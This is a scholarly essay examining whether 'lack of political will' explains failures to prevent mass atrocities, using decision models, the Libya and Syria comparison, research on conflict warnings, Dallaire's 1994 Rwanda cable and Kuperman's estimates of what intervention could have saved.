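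A better measure than determination to act is how much a leader wants the outcome and what he or she would give up for a plan that worked. *Understanding 'Political Will'* lists many reasons why leaders lose determination, including a belief that officials could not carry out the plan or that opponents would block it. A president who badly wants to stop a massacre, but is convinced that no available plan would work, will show little determination. If we call that a lack of will, we bring the cost account back in.

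The simple model of Power's argument can be extended to show the difference. Suppose a leader acts if

q × s × V + P > C

where V, P and C are the model's original terms (the value placed on the lives saved, the penalty for doing nothing and the expected losses from acting), q is how likely the leader thinks it is that the warning is true, and s is the chance that acting would succeed. Will in the narrow sense is mainly V, measured against the C that a leader would accept. On an arbitrary scale, let C be 40 and P be zero. A leader with V = 100 who is 90 percent sure of the warning and gives the plan an even chance gets 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45, and acts. Now change one number at a time:

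- If the warning is vague and q falls to 0.4, the total is 20 and the leader does nothing.
- If the plan is poor and s falls to 0.2, the total is 18 and the leader does nothing.
- If the leader cares less and V falls to 40, the total is also 18 and the leader does nothing.

Only the last leader lacks will, but the three look the same from outside. Even the original leader, who wants to act, may be unable to if action requires nine votes in the Security Council.

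Real decisions are messier than this, partly because the terms affect each other. For example, a leader with a low V may talk q down, which is motivated disbelief. In the model's terms, campaigners who set out to "build political will" are mostly trying to raise P. Pedley borrows a similar distinction between political *want*, *can* and *must*, in which *want* corresponds to V, *must* to P, and *can* roughly to s and C.

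A disadvantage of the narrow sense is that V is hard to observe. Whidden considers it nearly impossible to establish objectively whether a state acted out of interest, principle or both, and builds her own theory from more visible conditions. Still, how much a leader would give up is easier to establish than why, and a claim about how much can turn out to be wrong. If records show that a president committed substantial resources, took serious risks and still failed, then "he lacked the will" is false. In the broad sense, no such discovery could refute the claim, because its defender could always say that another component was missing.

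### Libya and Syria

In his doctoral thesis, Mark Whitlock tried to measure political will and use it to explain how governments respond to atrocities. He described the thesis in the Geneva Graduate Institute's *The role of political will in state responses to mass atrocity* (2024). He had worked on early-warning systems, and practitioners kept telling him that their systems worked reasonably well, though they could not predict what would trigger violence. The main obstacle, they said, was political will abroad.

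Whitlock classifies political will by attention and by valence, a psychologist's term for how positively or negatively someone regards something. This gives a four-level scale from "token" to "interventionist". A separate five-level scale covers what the state then did. Having two scales is the main advance, because it allows for a government with strong will that did little, or one with weak will that did a lot. Whitlock measures the will of the small national security teams that make these decisions, which also answers Hammergren's question about whose will counts.

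Whitlock then compared how the United States responded to atrocities in Libya and in Syria. His method comes from John Stuart Mill, who reasoned that if two things vary together, one probably causes the other or they share a common cause. Whitlock concluded that differences in will explain much of the difference in response. As a mechanism, he proposed that governments with the will to act look for like-minded partners, and that a coalition makes it harder for others to leave them with all the work and easier to defend the decision at home.

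The pairing has an obvious strength. Both crises began in early 2011, under the same American president, so neither his character nor the electoral calendar can easily account for the contrast at the start. The trouble is everything else that differed. Whidden compared the same two crises to explain the Security Council's decisions, and found these differences in 2011:

| | Libya | Syria |
|---|---|---|
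| Pace of killing | About 1,000 civilians believed dead within ten days | Reported deaths passed 1,000 after two and a half months |
| Ally among the permanent members | None | Russia, which sold it arms and had a naval base there |
| Security Council | Imposed sanctions on 26 February and authorised force on 17 March | Russia and China vetoed a threat of sanctions on 4 October |
| Regional organisations | Arab League asked for military intervention | Condemned the violence late and never asked for force |
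| Armed forces | Weaker | Stronger |
| Government's public line | Qaddafi called for the extermination of "cockroaches" | Assad promised reforms and shut out foreign journalists |

Each row gives a reason to expect a smaller American response in Syria even if Washington cared equally about both cases. Slower killing and a media blackout made the warnings less clear, a stronger army raised the likely losses, and the veto blocked a legal route. With two cases and at least six differences besides will, the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. Whitlock's mechanism adds to the problem, because partners were much easier to find for Libya. If a coalition makes action easier, the larger response there may owe as much to the Arab League as to the will of American officials.

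The two crises were also not independent, because the intervention in Libya made one in Syria harder. NATO's campaign in Libya continued until Qaddafi fell, and in October 2011 Russia's ambassador told the Security Council that it could not consider Syria separately from that experience.

The comparison is consistent with Whitlock's conclusion but does not isolate the effect of political will. It would be stronger if he could show, from evidence of what officials were prepared to risk or give up, that they wanted to protect Syrians less. "Lack of political will" also poorly describes what happened in the Security Council over Syria, because Russia was determined to protect Assad's government. It vetoed Britain's draft even though Britain had dropped immediate sanctions to win its support.

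### A procedure for testing the claim

Anyone who wants to claim that inaction came from a lack of will can make the claim testable in four steps.

1. **Name the people, the action and the dates.** "The international community lacked the will" fails here, because nobody can say whose papers to read. For a Council decision, go through the governments whose votes the action needed, one at a time.

2. **Measure will from evidence that predates the outcome.** Look for the money, senior officials' time and political favours that leaders spent on the problem, and for promises they could not break without embarrassment. Expressions of concern count for almost nothing. A refusal is most informative when the step was cheap and the official believed it would work. Hindsight is the usual source of error, because a reader who knows about the massacre will find callousness in an ordinary memo. One remedy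 is to have the documents rated by people who don't know which crisis they come from.

3. **Find a comparison case.** Ideally the same leaders faced a similar warning, with similar options and rules, and there is separate evidence that they cared more or less about the result. Leave out cases where intervention was never possible. Whidden excludes military action against permanent members of the Council and other nuclear powers, and inaction there says very little about will.

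4. **Write down what would refute the claim before looking at the records.** If no finding could do so, the claim is still circular.

The circular version of Saideman's Syria example is "The United States did not protect Syrian civilians in 2011 because it lacked the political will." A testable version would be "Between March and October 2011, President Obama and his senior advisers would have accepted much smaller losses to protect Syrian civilians than they had accepted to protect Libyans, even for a plan they thought equally likely to work."

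The rewritten claim is about how much particular people, in a particular period, would have sacrificed to act. Records from those months could test it by showing whether the president asked for military options, how much intelligence effort went to Syria, and what Washington offered Russia for its vote or Arab governments for their support. Libya is the comparison case, with the weaknesses already described. A second comparison is with measures that a veto could not block. The United States could impose its own sanctions on Syria without anyone's permission, and it did so in 2011. Those sanctions rule out the crudest version of the claim, that Washington was unwilling to do anything, but they required little sacrifice and so show only a little will.

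The claim that a lack of political will explains inaction in Syria would be false if the records showed that Obama was ready to accept losses on the scale of the Libya intervention, but gave up because his advisers told him that Syria's army was too strong or that no allies would join. The difficulty of acting would then be the explanation. The claim would stand if officials had turned down easy measures that they expected to work and that needed no UN Security Council vote.

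A file with no military plans in it would be harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody cared enough to ask for a plan. Or officials may have cared a good deal but seen no point in asking because they expected a Russian veto, much as Dallaire had trimmed his request for troops. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a record of what the officials expected at the time.

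## Checking whether the warning could be acted on

Records of what officials expected at the time can also show whether the warning gave them anything to act on, which needs to be settled before judging their will. A warning is actionable if it is specific, credible and early enough to allow a choice of response, and this depends on who receives it. A general can use the location of an arms cache, while a foreign minister may need to know what the weapons are for.

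The way to check is to reconstruct the message as one recipient saw it on one date, by asking:

- Who sent it, and did the recipient have reason to trust the sender?
- Who received it, and could that person order a response?
- How specific was it about the place, time, scale and perpetrators?
- How well did it fit the other reports the recipient had?
- What did the sender want the recipient to do?

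Many supposed warnings are only signs of danger. *Preventing the Bloodbath* (Dorn, Matloff and Matthews, 1999) sorts the early signals in Rwanda into illegal arms, informers, plots, propaganda, militias and human rights abuses. None of these was a warning until someone told a particular recipient what harm to expect. Researchers often disagree about whether anyone gave early warning of a conflict, and *Early Warning of Armed Conflict* attributes this to the different standards they apply.

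Even the word "genocide" can leave the scale of the expected killing unclear. Howard Adelman and Astri Suhrke, who evaluated early warning in Rwanda, argued in a passage Woocher quotes that the word's legal use had weakened it as an alarm. If the killing of 300 Tutsi already counted as genocide, a reader warned of more genocide might expect a few hundred more deaths. Ndiaye's August 1993 report, which discussed whether the term applied to past massacres, could be read that way.

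### Reading the file without knowing the ending

Hindsight bias is the most common error in this check, and it is hard to correct. For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people judged that ending to have been more likely all along, and they changed their minds about which facts had mattered, even when the ending was false.

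Knowing the outcome also makes people more likely to assign blame. The online essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. The city counted as negligent if the foreseeable chance of flooding exceeded 10 percent. Of those who did not know what had happened, 76 percent thought a flood was too unlikely for the city to need precautions. Of those who knew that a flood had occurred, 57 percent found the city negligent. The experimenters told a third group about the flood and instructed them to avoid hindsight bias, but 56 percent still found the city negligent.

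An analyst therefore needs more than the intention to be fair. Blind rating helps here, as it does with evidence of will, but only if the file given to raters contains everything the recipient had received by the date in question, including reassuring messages and alarms about other countries. For Rwanda in early March 1994, the file would have to include both Dallaire's January cable and his 2 March message discounting an ethnic motive.

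### Warnings as attempts to persuade

Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, was puzzled by the claim that leaders had ignored plentiful, timely and accurate warnings about Rwanda. He used a European Research Council grant to assemble a team to study why such good warnings would be disregarded, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). The main result is a book by Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), *Warning about War*, which treats a warning as an attempt to persuade someone.

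The opening chapter, *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, asks when a warning leads policymakers to pay more attention, then change their attitudes, and finally mobilise for action. *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem*, an earlier article by Meyer, Otto and colleagues (2010), divided the process into four steps, in which policymakers notice a warning, accept it, give it priority and respond. The third step is easy to overlook, but an official can believe a warning completely and still rank it below other crises.

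The chapter *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* also distinguishes three claims that a warning may make: what is likely to happen (knowledge), why it matters to the recipient (relevance), and what to do about it (action). In the model of a leader's decision used earlier, the first claim should raise q, the leader's estimate that the warning is true. The second affects V or P by connecting the danger to something the leader values or to a penalty for doing nothing. The third affects s and C, because a good plan is more likely to succeed and may require less sacrifice. A leader may believe a warning that makes only the first claim and still not act on it.

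Meyer and his co-authors compared three states (the United States, Britain and Germany) and three organisations (the UN, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe). They looked in depth at four conflicts: Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They followed warnings that travelled up inside a bureaucracy, from diplomats and intelligence analysts, as well as those that came from journalists and non-governmental organisations. The concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), names six factors that matter most:

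- how difficult the conflict was to diagnose
- how much the recipients had at stake politically in the country
- the abilities and credibility of the officials who warned
- how far a small group of capable, credible outsiders took up the cause
- how many other problems competed for attention
- the biases already built into policy

Their findings about the supply of warnings do the most damage to the political-will explanation. They found that earlier researchers had counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Most analytical reports on foreign countries were not labelled as warnings, or their authors hedged the warning, worded it obscurely or buried it in routine reporting. Intelligence specialists have reached a similar view from other cases. A review in the CIA's journal reports that the essays in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) often recommend issuing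 warnings as separate documents.

A warning's source mattered more than its content, according to King's College London's *More About Foresight*, a summary of the project's findings from 2011. Better content could increase a warning's effect, but only certain sources had a chance of being noticed. The most influential were senior officials who had recently been in the country and whom recipients saw as one of their own, with a similar outlook and some personal connection. The next most influential were articles in serious newspapers by journalists with a record of good work on the region. Organisations such as the International Crisis Group had less influence.

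In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) adds that effective warners take professional risks and understand what decision-makers care about. One of the most successful warnings his team found described the suffering and explained how the conflict would affect evangelical Christian voters and the government's electoral prospects. Mukesh Kapila, a senior official, risked his career in 2004 by warning about Darfur on BBC radio.

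Chiara De Franco has since questioned the assumption that earlier warnings are better. In her contribution to *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022), she notes that a warning can come too early to be useful to someone already busy with current crises. Meyer thinks the best warnings include options that leaders can act on today, but he admits that warners lose credibility if they propose something leaders consider politically impossible. In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) advise organisations that can't offer credible proposals to concentrate on good reporting.

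Casey Barrs of the Cuny Center, replying to the 2010 article, pointed out that families and villages also use warnings, to get people and property out of danger. He thinks outsiders neglect this use because supporting it means planning for their own failure to prevent the violence. A warning too vague for the Security Council to act on might still be enough for a family deciding whether to leave.

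The persuasion theory could become circular in the same way as the political-will explanation, if an analyst calls a warning unpersuasive only because nobody acted on it. Meyer and his co-authors guard against this by measuring a warning's effect at each stage, so they can count it as having changed beliefs even if no action followed. But three of their six factors (stakes, competing problems and policy biases) describe the recipients, and a source's credibility also depends partly on the recipient. If ministers believe only people who resemble them, they will reject a well-informed stranger's warning for reasons that have little to do with its clarity. The theory therefore offers an alternative to the political-will explanation mainly in its findings about hedged and hidden warnings.

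### The cable of January 1994

When the *New Yorker* published the story of Dallaire's cable in May 1998, IPS News (1998) quoted a statement blaming "the lack of political will, not the lack of information". *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), the Rwanda chapter of *Warning about War*, disputes that view. It finds that most of the sources people cite as warnings of the genocide contained no warning, and that they gave a more ambiguous picture than later writers suggest. It concludes that communicating warnings persuasively was at least as much of a problem as the will and ability to respond.

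The cable is the best candidate for an exception. Most of what follows comes from documents that the National Security Archive (2014) published with the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. On 10 January 1994, UNAMIR officers met Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, who described himself as a top-level trainer in the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. That night Dallaire cabled headquarters to report what Turatsinze had said. According to Turatsinze, the army was helping to train the militia, and he had been ordered to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, he suspected so that they could be exterminated. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in twenty minutes. He also described a plan to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. He offered to lead the UN to an arms cache in return for protection for himself and his family.

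| Question | The cable | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Kigali, and a cache the informant would point out | Precise for the weapons, silent on the rest of Rwanda |
| Time | A raid within 36 hours, but no date for any killing | Precise only for the raid |
| Scale | Up to 1,000 deaths in twenty minutes | A capacity to kill, with no forecast of the total |
| Perpetrators | The Interahamwe, with help from the army | Precise |
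| Credibility | One informant, whom nobody had yet checked | Weak at first |
| Request | Approval to take the informant out of Rwanda, and notice of a raid | Clear |

The Mémorial de la Shoah, a Holocaust museum in Paris, considers the cable very precise about the course of the coming genocide. It was precise about the Belgians, as the killings of 7 April and Belgium's withdrawal showed. But a reader in January could not have learned from it that the killing would begin in April or spread across the whole country.

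Dallaire wrote that he could not fully rule out a trap. The politician who had arranged the contact, Faustin Twagiramungu, was a leading opponent of President Habyarimana and stood to gain if the ruling party was discredited. UNAMIR had no professional unit for evaluating intelligence, so it sent Turatsinze's reports to Belgian military intelligence in Brussels. The analyst there, Major Hock, regarded him as a deserter who might be spreading disinformation or trying to win asylum. On 2 February Hock dismissed the information about weapons as neither very reliable nor particularly usable. The French embassy in Kigali, however, had called the information serious and plausible on 12 January and noted that it coincided with a rise in violence, though it also said it might be a manoeuvre against the president.

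Peacekeepers soon confirmed the warning's claim about weapons. On the evening of 12 January, Turatsinze took one of them into the party's headquarters and showed him about 50 automatic rifles. The next evening he led them to three more sites, including one with more than 100. He never confirmed the claim about extermination. When UNAMIR officers asked to see his lists of Tutsi, he asked about his own security instead. He had offered to move weapons from his home to the party building so that a raid there would find more, which suggests he was willing to arrange the evidence.

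The international tribunal that tried the organisers of the genocide later accepted only part of his account. Its judges found that the army had armed and trained the militia. They were not convinced that the purpose at that time was to exterminate the Tutsi, because the army might have been preparing for renewed war with the RPF. They also held that his predictions coming true in April did not prove that his information had been reliable in January. The hindsight experiments give reason for the same caution.

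Most members of the UN Security Council did not receive Dallaire's warning. According to a list of the cables that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum holds, Dallaire addressed his to General Maurice Baril, the military adviser at headquarters, and the replies went out under Kofi Annan's name. Lynch (2015) reported in *Foreign Policy* that the Council never saw the cable. UN officials in Kigali did brief some Western diplomats. Lynch lists the United States, Britain and Belgium, while Anthony Goodman, a journalist, reported that headquarters had authorised Dallaire to tell the American, French and Belgian ambassadors. The French embassy's dispatch of 12 January confirms that France was told. Secrecy is a poor excuse for not briefing the whole Council. Rwanda held a seat, so a briefing would have alerted its government, but headquarters had already instructed Dallaire to take the matter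 to Habyarimana himself.

The cable contained two warnings of very different quality. The warning about the weapons was specific, and peacekeepers had checked it within three days. Headquarters refused the raid because it thought the mandate did not allow one, not because the warning was vague. It would hardly have sent Dallaire to confront the president over information it considered worthless. The warning about extermination had no date and rested on one doubtful source. That weakness is a serious explanation for the failure to send thousands more troops in January. It no longer explains inaction after some time in April, when reports of the killing replaced predictions of it.

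### What statistical forecasts can add

An informant's credibility would matter less if analysts could tell from general data which crises end in genocide. Harff built a model to do this. Besides autocracy, a past genocide and an exclusionary ideology, Woocher lists three risk factors in it: the magnitude of recent political upheaval, a ruling elite from an ethnic minority, and low openness to trade. The model was 74 percent accurate on past crises, but a recipient deciding whether to act on a warning needs to know what share of the model's alarms are true.

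To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10 out of 100 crises become genocides, and that a model correctly classifies 74 percent of the crises that do and 74 percent of those that don't.

| | Genocide follows | No genocide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alarm | 7.4 | 23.4 | 30.8 |
| Model raises no alarm | 2.6 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Only 7.4 of the 30.8 alarms, or about 24 percent, are true. False alarms outnumber true ones because crises without genocide are nine times as common as crises with it.

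Harff's actual results were better, because genocide or political mass killing followed 35 of the 126 crises in the data (28 percent). The model flagged 51 crises, and 26 of them (about half) led to mass killing. So did 9 of the 75 crises it did not flag (12 percent).

Whether a 24 percent chance is enough to act on depends on what the recipient would have to do. With V = 100 and s = 0.5, as in the earlier example, a leader who puts q at 0.24 can expect a benefit of 12 from acting. That justifies sending an envoy at a burden of 5, but not an intervention at a burden of 40. People may not weigh false alarms and misses well, though. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, tested how much people would pay for warnings of varying quality. Participants did not fully adjust for the cost of false alarms when the danger was unlikely, or for the cost of misses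 when it was likely. The researchers think people don't distinguish between the two errors.

Woocher had four other criticisms. Almost half of the past episodes moved too fast for an annual list. In Burundi, the civil violence and the mass killing both began in August 1988, so a list drawn up that January would have left the country out. Fighting broke out in Darfur in early 2003, but Harff's list of January 2004 named southerners and the Nuba as Sudan's likely victims and did not mention the people of Darfur. Harff had also not reported testing the model on cases other than those she used to build it, and a model that fits past events closely may forecast new ones poorly. Finally, outsiders can do little about most of the risk factors. They can't undo a past genocide or quickly change a ruling elite's ideology.

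Current warning systems forecast different things, and their warnings still need careful interpretation. For example, the Early Warning Project's 7.5 percent risk estimate for India could not justify a military deployment on its own.

Researchers in Sweden run the Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which makes monthly forecasts. When its director, Håvard Hegre, described it in the collection by Zapata and colleagues, it estimated whether political violence would kill at least 25 people in a given country and month. Hegre thought such thresholds threw away useful information. If 1,000 people died in a month, a test with a threshold of 1,000 would count forecasts of 200 and 900 deaths as equally wrong. His team was working on forecasts of the number of deaths, which would help recipients judge the scale of the violence. Neither approach identifies the perpetrators' plans, so warnings of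 imminent killing still depend on people like Dallaire's informant.

### When recipients want a warning to be vague

Defenders of the political-will explanation can reply that recipients often find a warning vague because they don't want to believe it. George and Holl illustrate this motivated disbelief with two early Cold War crises. In the spring of 1948 Soviet forces began to obstruct Western traffic to Berlin. Taking the threat of a full blockade seriously would have forced Western governments to decide whether to fight for the city, negotiate or leave, and they were unprepared when the blockade began in June. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left South Korea outside the Pacific line that the United States undertook to defend. Before North Korea invaded that June, accepting warnings of an attack would have required officials to reopen that policy.

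President Truman committed American troops within a week of the invasion of South Korea, so his administration cared a great deal about the outcome. Before the invasion, officials had avoided an unwelcome decision while they could still hope not to need it. Leaders who have plenty of will in the narrow sense can therefore still show motivated disbelief, and finding it does not prove that they put a low value on the victims.

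One way to tell honest doubt from motivated disbelief is to check whether officials asked for more information. Those who honestly find a warning unclear will usually ask, especially if asking is easy, whereas those who fear the answer have a reason not to. Power's finding that no senior American policymaker seems to have ordered satellite photographs or intercepts in Rwanda is consistent with fear of the answer, though overload could also explain it. Another way is to compare the standards of proof officials applied to different reports. If they accepted a single informant's report when it supported what they already planned to do, but demanded corroboration when acting on a report would have required troops, their doubts were probably motivated.

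Belgium had soldiers in Kigali, and the informant had predicted an attack on them, so Belgian officials had a strong reason to find out whether he was telling the truth. Hock's doubts are therefore harder to dismiss as an excuse, though they don't justify the lack of further checks. In 1997 a Belgian Senate inquiry criticised Hock and his service for paying too little attention to the informant.

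Unwillingness can also affect a warning before anyone sends it. De Franco found that a legalistic culture in some organisations discourages the bold statement that a genocide warning requires, and that analysts need to be ready to risk their careers. If they expect their superiors to resent the message, they will hedge it. Meyer himself accepts that the main explanation may sometimes be that leaders can't deal with uncomfortable advice. A blunt first draft or a private letter, for example, would be evidence that the sender wrote something weaker than they believed. If the analyst was just as unsure in private, the warning was vague because the situation was unclear.

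### Precise warnings that still failed

A second reply is that clear warnings often fail too. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American intelligence agencies identified the likely invasion, its timing and several forms it might take. The CIA's director flew to Moscow to deliver a warning, and the American government released intelligence to the public at an unusual pace. In an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a former intelligence officer with nearly three decades' experience argues that governments nonetheless responded late. They had begun planning sanctions, but waited until Russian forces had crossed the border to impose the most serious ones and to substantially increase weapons deliveries.

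The warnings about Ukraine in 2022 were of invasion and not specifically of atrocities, but they show that making a warning more precise is not enough to produce adequate prevention. They do not show that vagueness never matters. The warnings did produce some action, and several European governments doubted until very late that Russia would invade, although American officials had shared what they knew. In the persuasion theory's terms, the warnings got everyone's attention but did not change everyone's beliefs.

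The case also doesn't clearly point to a lack of will. The article's author ran a large company's intelligence team at the time. His team predicted the start of the war to within a day, and the company moved its people before the invasion. The governments had similar warnings, but the company only had to protect its own staff, which was within its power and not very expensive. Governments had to change the mind of a nuclear-armed state's leader, and sanctions could no longer have served as a threat once imposed. Showing that governments lacked the will would require evidence that they expected earlier sanctions or weapons to work and still held them back.

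## Checking what action would have cost and achieved

Blaming leaders for lacking the will to stop a massacre assumes that they had an option that would have worked without unacceptable losses. If they had no such option, greater concern for the victims would have made no difference. The accusation therefore depends on a claim about what would have happened had someone acted differently. Warnings seldom come with a plan of action. According to *Warning Without Response*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, early-warning systems rarely lead to timely political action or to measures designed specifically to prevent conflict.

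How much blame leaders deserve depends partly on what an action would really have achieved, but to explain why they did nothing, we need to know what they believed at the time. Even if a rescue was hopeless, that can't be why the government stayed out if nobody in government looked into whether it could work.

### A decision rule

A simple rule is to act if

p × e × L > C

where p is the chance that the atrocity will happen if nobody acts, e is the share of the harm that the action would prevent, L is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of acting, in comparable terms. The earlier model of a leader's decision was meant to predict behaviour, while this rule asks whether the action is worth taking. Will comes in when someone has to decide how many lives saved would justify the dead soldiers, the money and the political trouble.

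Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a massacre that would kill 500,000 people, and an intervention would prevent a quarter of the deaths. The expected number of lives saved is 0.2 × 0.25 × 500,000 = 25,000. This figure averages an 80 percent chance that the intervention saves nobody, because there would have been no massacre, and a 20 percent chance that it saves 125,000 people.

Suppose a president would accept the burdens of this intervention to save at least 15,000 lives. That threshold represents the president's will, and it stays the same in every row of the table while the advisers' estimates change.

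| Advice to the president | p | e | Expected lives saved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.2 | 0.25 | 25,000 | Act |
| The massacre is less likely | 0.1 | 0.25 | 12,500 | Stay out |
| The plan is less effective | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10,000 | Stay out |

Honest experts could easily disagree by this much about either number. They can also misjudge L. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) recalls that the US embassy in Kigali, relying more on intuition than hard data, warned Washington of massive political violence but did not foresee how large or ferocious it would be.

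Timing makes the choice harder because e tends to fall as p rises. Before a massacre, p is low, but e may be high and C fairly small. Once the killing is under way, p is 1, but many of the victims are already dead and saving the rest may require sending an army.

### How many lives an American division could have saved

The most detailed estimate of e for Rwanda is discouraging. In *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, Kuperman argues that troops sent as soon as Western governments recognised a nationwide genocide could have saved at most a quarter of the 500,000 Tutsi who died. He bases this on the pace of the killing, when Washington could have known about it, and the limits of airlift.

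The violence began on 7 April in most of Rwanda. Tutsi fled to churches, schools and stadiums, where for several days they could often hold off crowds armed mainly with machetes and clubs. By about 13 April, soldiers and police were arriving with rifles and grenades. They and the militias had destroyed most of these refuges before 21 April, and by then perhaps 250,000 Tutsi were dead.

Kuperman argues that Clinton could not have known about the genocide before about 20 April, because until then most press reports described a civil war, focused on Kigali and suggested that the violence was dying down. On 18 April the *New York Times* was still reporting 20,000 deaths, roughly a tenth of the true number.

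Rwanda is landlocked, so American planes would have had to carry troops and equipment about 10,000 miles to a few small airfields. Kuperman calculated that 13,500 soldiers and their equipment would weigh 26,550 tons. At 800 tons a day, which he considers optimistic, the airlift would have taken 33 days, or about 40 with loading and other delays. Paratroopers could have seized Kigali airport within four days, and the force could have controlled the capital within about two weeks. But the force would not have stopped the large-scale killing in the countryside until the fourth or fifth week.

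He compared three interventions, each ordered on about 20 April:

| Intervention | Area | End of large-scale killing there | Tutsi lives saved | Share of all Tutsi victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A division of about 15,000 troops | Whole country | 15 to 25 May | 125,000 | 25% |
| A brigade of 6,000 | South and west, away from the civil war | 11 May | 100,000 | 20% |
| Air power alone | Whole country, from bases in neighbouring states | No date given | 75,000 | 15% |

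The brigade does almost as well as the division because it would have avoided the fighting between the two armies and gone sooner to where most Tutsi lived. More than doubling the force saves only another 25,000 people. A government that considers only the largest option may therefore reject intervention when a smaller one would have been worthwhile. The figure for air power is the least reliable of the three, because Kuperman simply assumed that it would prevent half of the deaths after late April.

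Kuperman's "quarter" is also easy to misread, because it is a share of all the deaths in the genocide, including the 250,000 people killed before his imagined order went out. The division would have saved half of the 250,000 who were still to die, and half is the more relevant share because a president deciding on 20 April could do nothing for the dead. His estimate of the number saved may be too low as well. He started from a Tutsi population of 650,000, while the local records that Verpoorten used imply about 812,000. If the same proportions held, the division would have saved about 156,000 people.

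### The case for 5,000 troops

General Dallaire believed that 5,000 troops with the right mandate could have stopped most of the killing. In January 1997 the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, Georgetown University's diplomacy institute and the US Army brought senior officers together to assess his claim. In *Preventing Genocide*, the report on that meeting, Feil (1998) agreed that a modern force of 5,000, mostly from one country, could have significantly changed the outcome if it had arrived between 7 and 21 April 1994.

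Dallaire's plan used five infantry battalions. Two would fly into Kigali and secure the city while special forces silenced the extremist radio stations. A third battalion would drive south from Uganda through eastern Rwanda, and the last two would move into the north-west and west. The force would spread into the far south only after that.

Some of the officers thought this sequence left too much to the two Rwandan armies. Soldiers on the ground would struggle to tell genocide from civil war. Acting only against the killers would look like helping the RPF, which was winning and might not stop its advance. These officers wanted to land the whole force at once and suppress all violence, though they still thought about 5,000 troops would be enough. The panel considered American participation essential, and moving a suitable brigade would have taken 90 to 100 flights by large transport aircraft.

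The panel's case is weakest where it assumes that early action in Kigali could have kept the killing from spreading. *A solution from hell* (Wertheim, 2010) notes that later research found killing all over the country within days, with the deadliest massacres starting on 11 April. It adds that Dallaire, when he first asked for 5,000 troops on 10 April, wanted them only to secure Kigali. Kuperman estimates that troops requested that day could hardly have begun major operations before 20 April, when the panel's window was about to close.

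There was still some time to prevent large-scale killing in two areas with many Tutsi. In Butare, in the south, a Tutsi prefect kept the area fairly calm until the government removed him on 18 April. In Gitarama, in the centre, large-scale killing began only around 21 April. Troops who reached either place by 20 April might have saved tens of thousands of people. But under Dallaire's plan, troops would have reached Butare only in the third phase, and he did not know then how far the killing extended beyond the capital.

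The panel's better argument was that foreign troops might have frightened the killers into stopping. One member who had been in Rwanda thought the genocide began in earnest only when the extremists sensed that nobody would intervene. The troops who evacuated foreigners in April met no opposition, and neither did a French force that went into the south-west in late June.

Kuperman expects the opposite, that news of an intervention would have given the organisers a reason to finish quickly and eliminate witnesses. They were already guilty of genocide and could not have hoped for forgiveness if they stopped halfway. Militias did hurry to kill the remaining Tutsi ahead of the RPF's advance. Wertheim points to Kosovo in 1999, where Serb forces sped up their ethnic cleansing when NATO started bombing. So e might have been negative for people the troops could not reach in time.

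Neither side has decisive evidence about what the killers would have done. Dallaire was a member of the panel, so it was not an independent check on him. His claim that 5,000 troops could have saved a great many people is plausible, but the stronger claim that they could have prevented the genocide after 6 April conflicts with what researchers now know about its pace.

### Two days or two weeks

Des Forges (2000), in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, replied to Kuperman that American officials knew enough within two days. They knew that extremists had murdered Rwanda's legitimate leaders, armed and trained militias, and were claiming control of the government. She argues that a State Department briefing on 8 April shows they also knew that soldiers were killing Tutsi and that the violence was not limited to the capital. Some had seen a CIA study from about three months earlier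 that predicted half a million deaths if violence resumed.

In a rejoinder printed with Des Forges's reply, Kuperman said that the CIA study was a low-level analysis with three scenarios, only one of which involved killing on that scale. He added that Des Forges had not raised the possibility of genocide in a newspaper article on 17 April. She had also accused him of exaggerating the speed of the killing, and he answered by quoting her 1999 book, which put the dead at "hundreds of thousands" after two weeks.

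Kuperman makes the stronger case about speed, but he requires too much certainty about what officials knew. The decision rule uses probabilities, so a president does not have to be sure of genocide. An official who on 8 April saw a one-in-five chance of half a million deaths already had a strong reason to prepare troops and demand better information.

However, even if Des Forges is right about what Washington knew, troops sent from the United States would have come too late to save most of the victims. If Clinton had given Kuperman's order on 8 April instead of 20 April, the brigade would have stopped the large-scale killing in its zone by about 29 April, and the division would have stopped it across the country between 3 and 13 May. On Kuperman's figures, about two thirds of the victims were dead by the end of April.

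### Wertheim's criticism of Power

Wertheim objects that Power's book *A Problem from Hell* condemned American inaction in one genocide after another but "presented no extended counterfactual scenarios". He thinks a serious case for intervention has to describe how troops would stop the killing, what would happen afterwards and how a president would keep the public's support.

In Rwanda, the RPF demanded that the existing peacekeepers leave and threatened to fight any new force, so American troops might have had to fight both sides. Policing normally takes 13 to 20 troops for every thousand inhabitants, so policing eight million Rwandans would have taken more than 100,000. Nobody in Congress publicly urged military intervention, and a president who sent troops might have lost what support there was after the first casualties.

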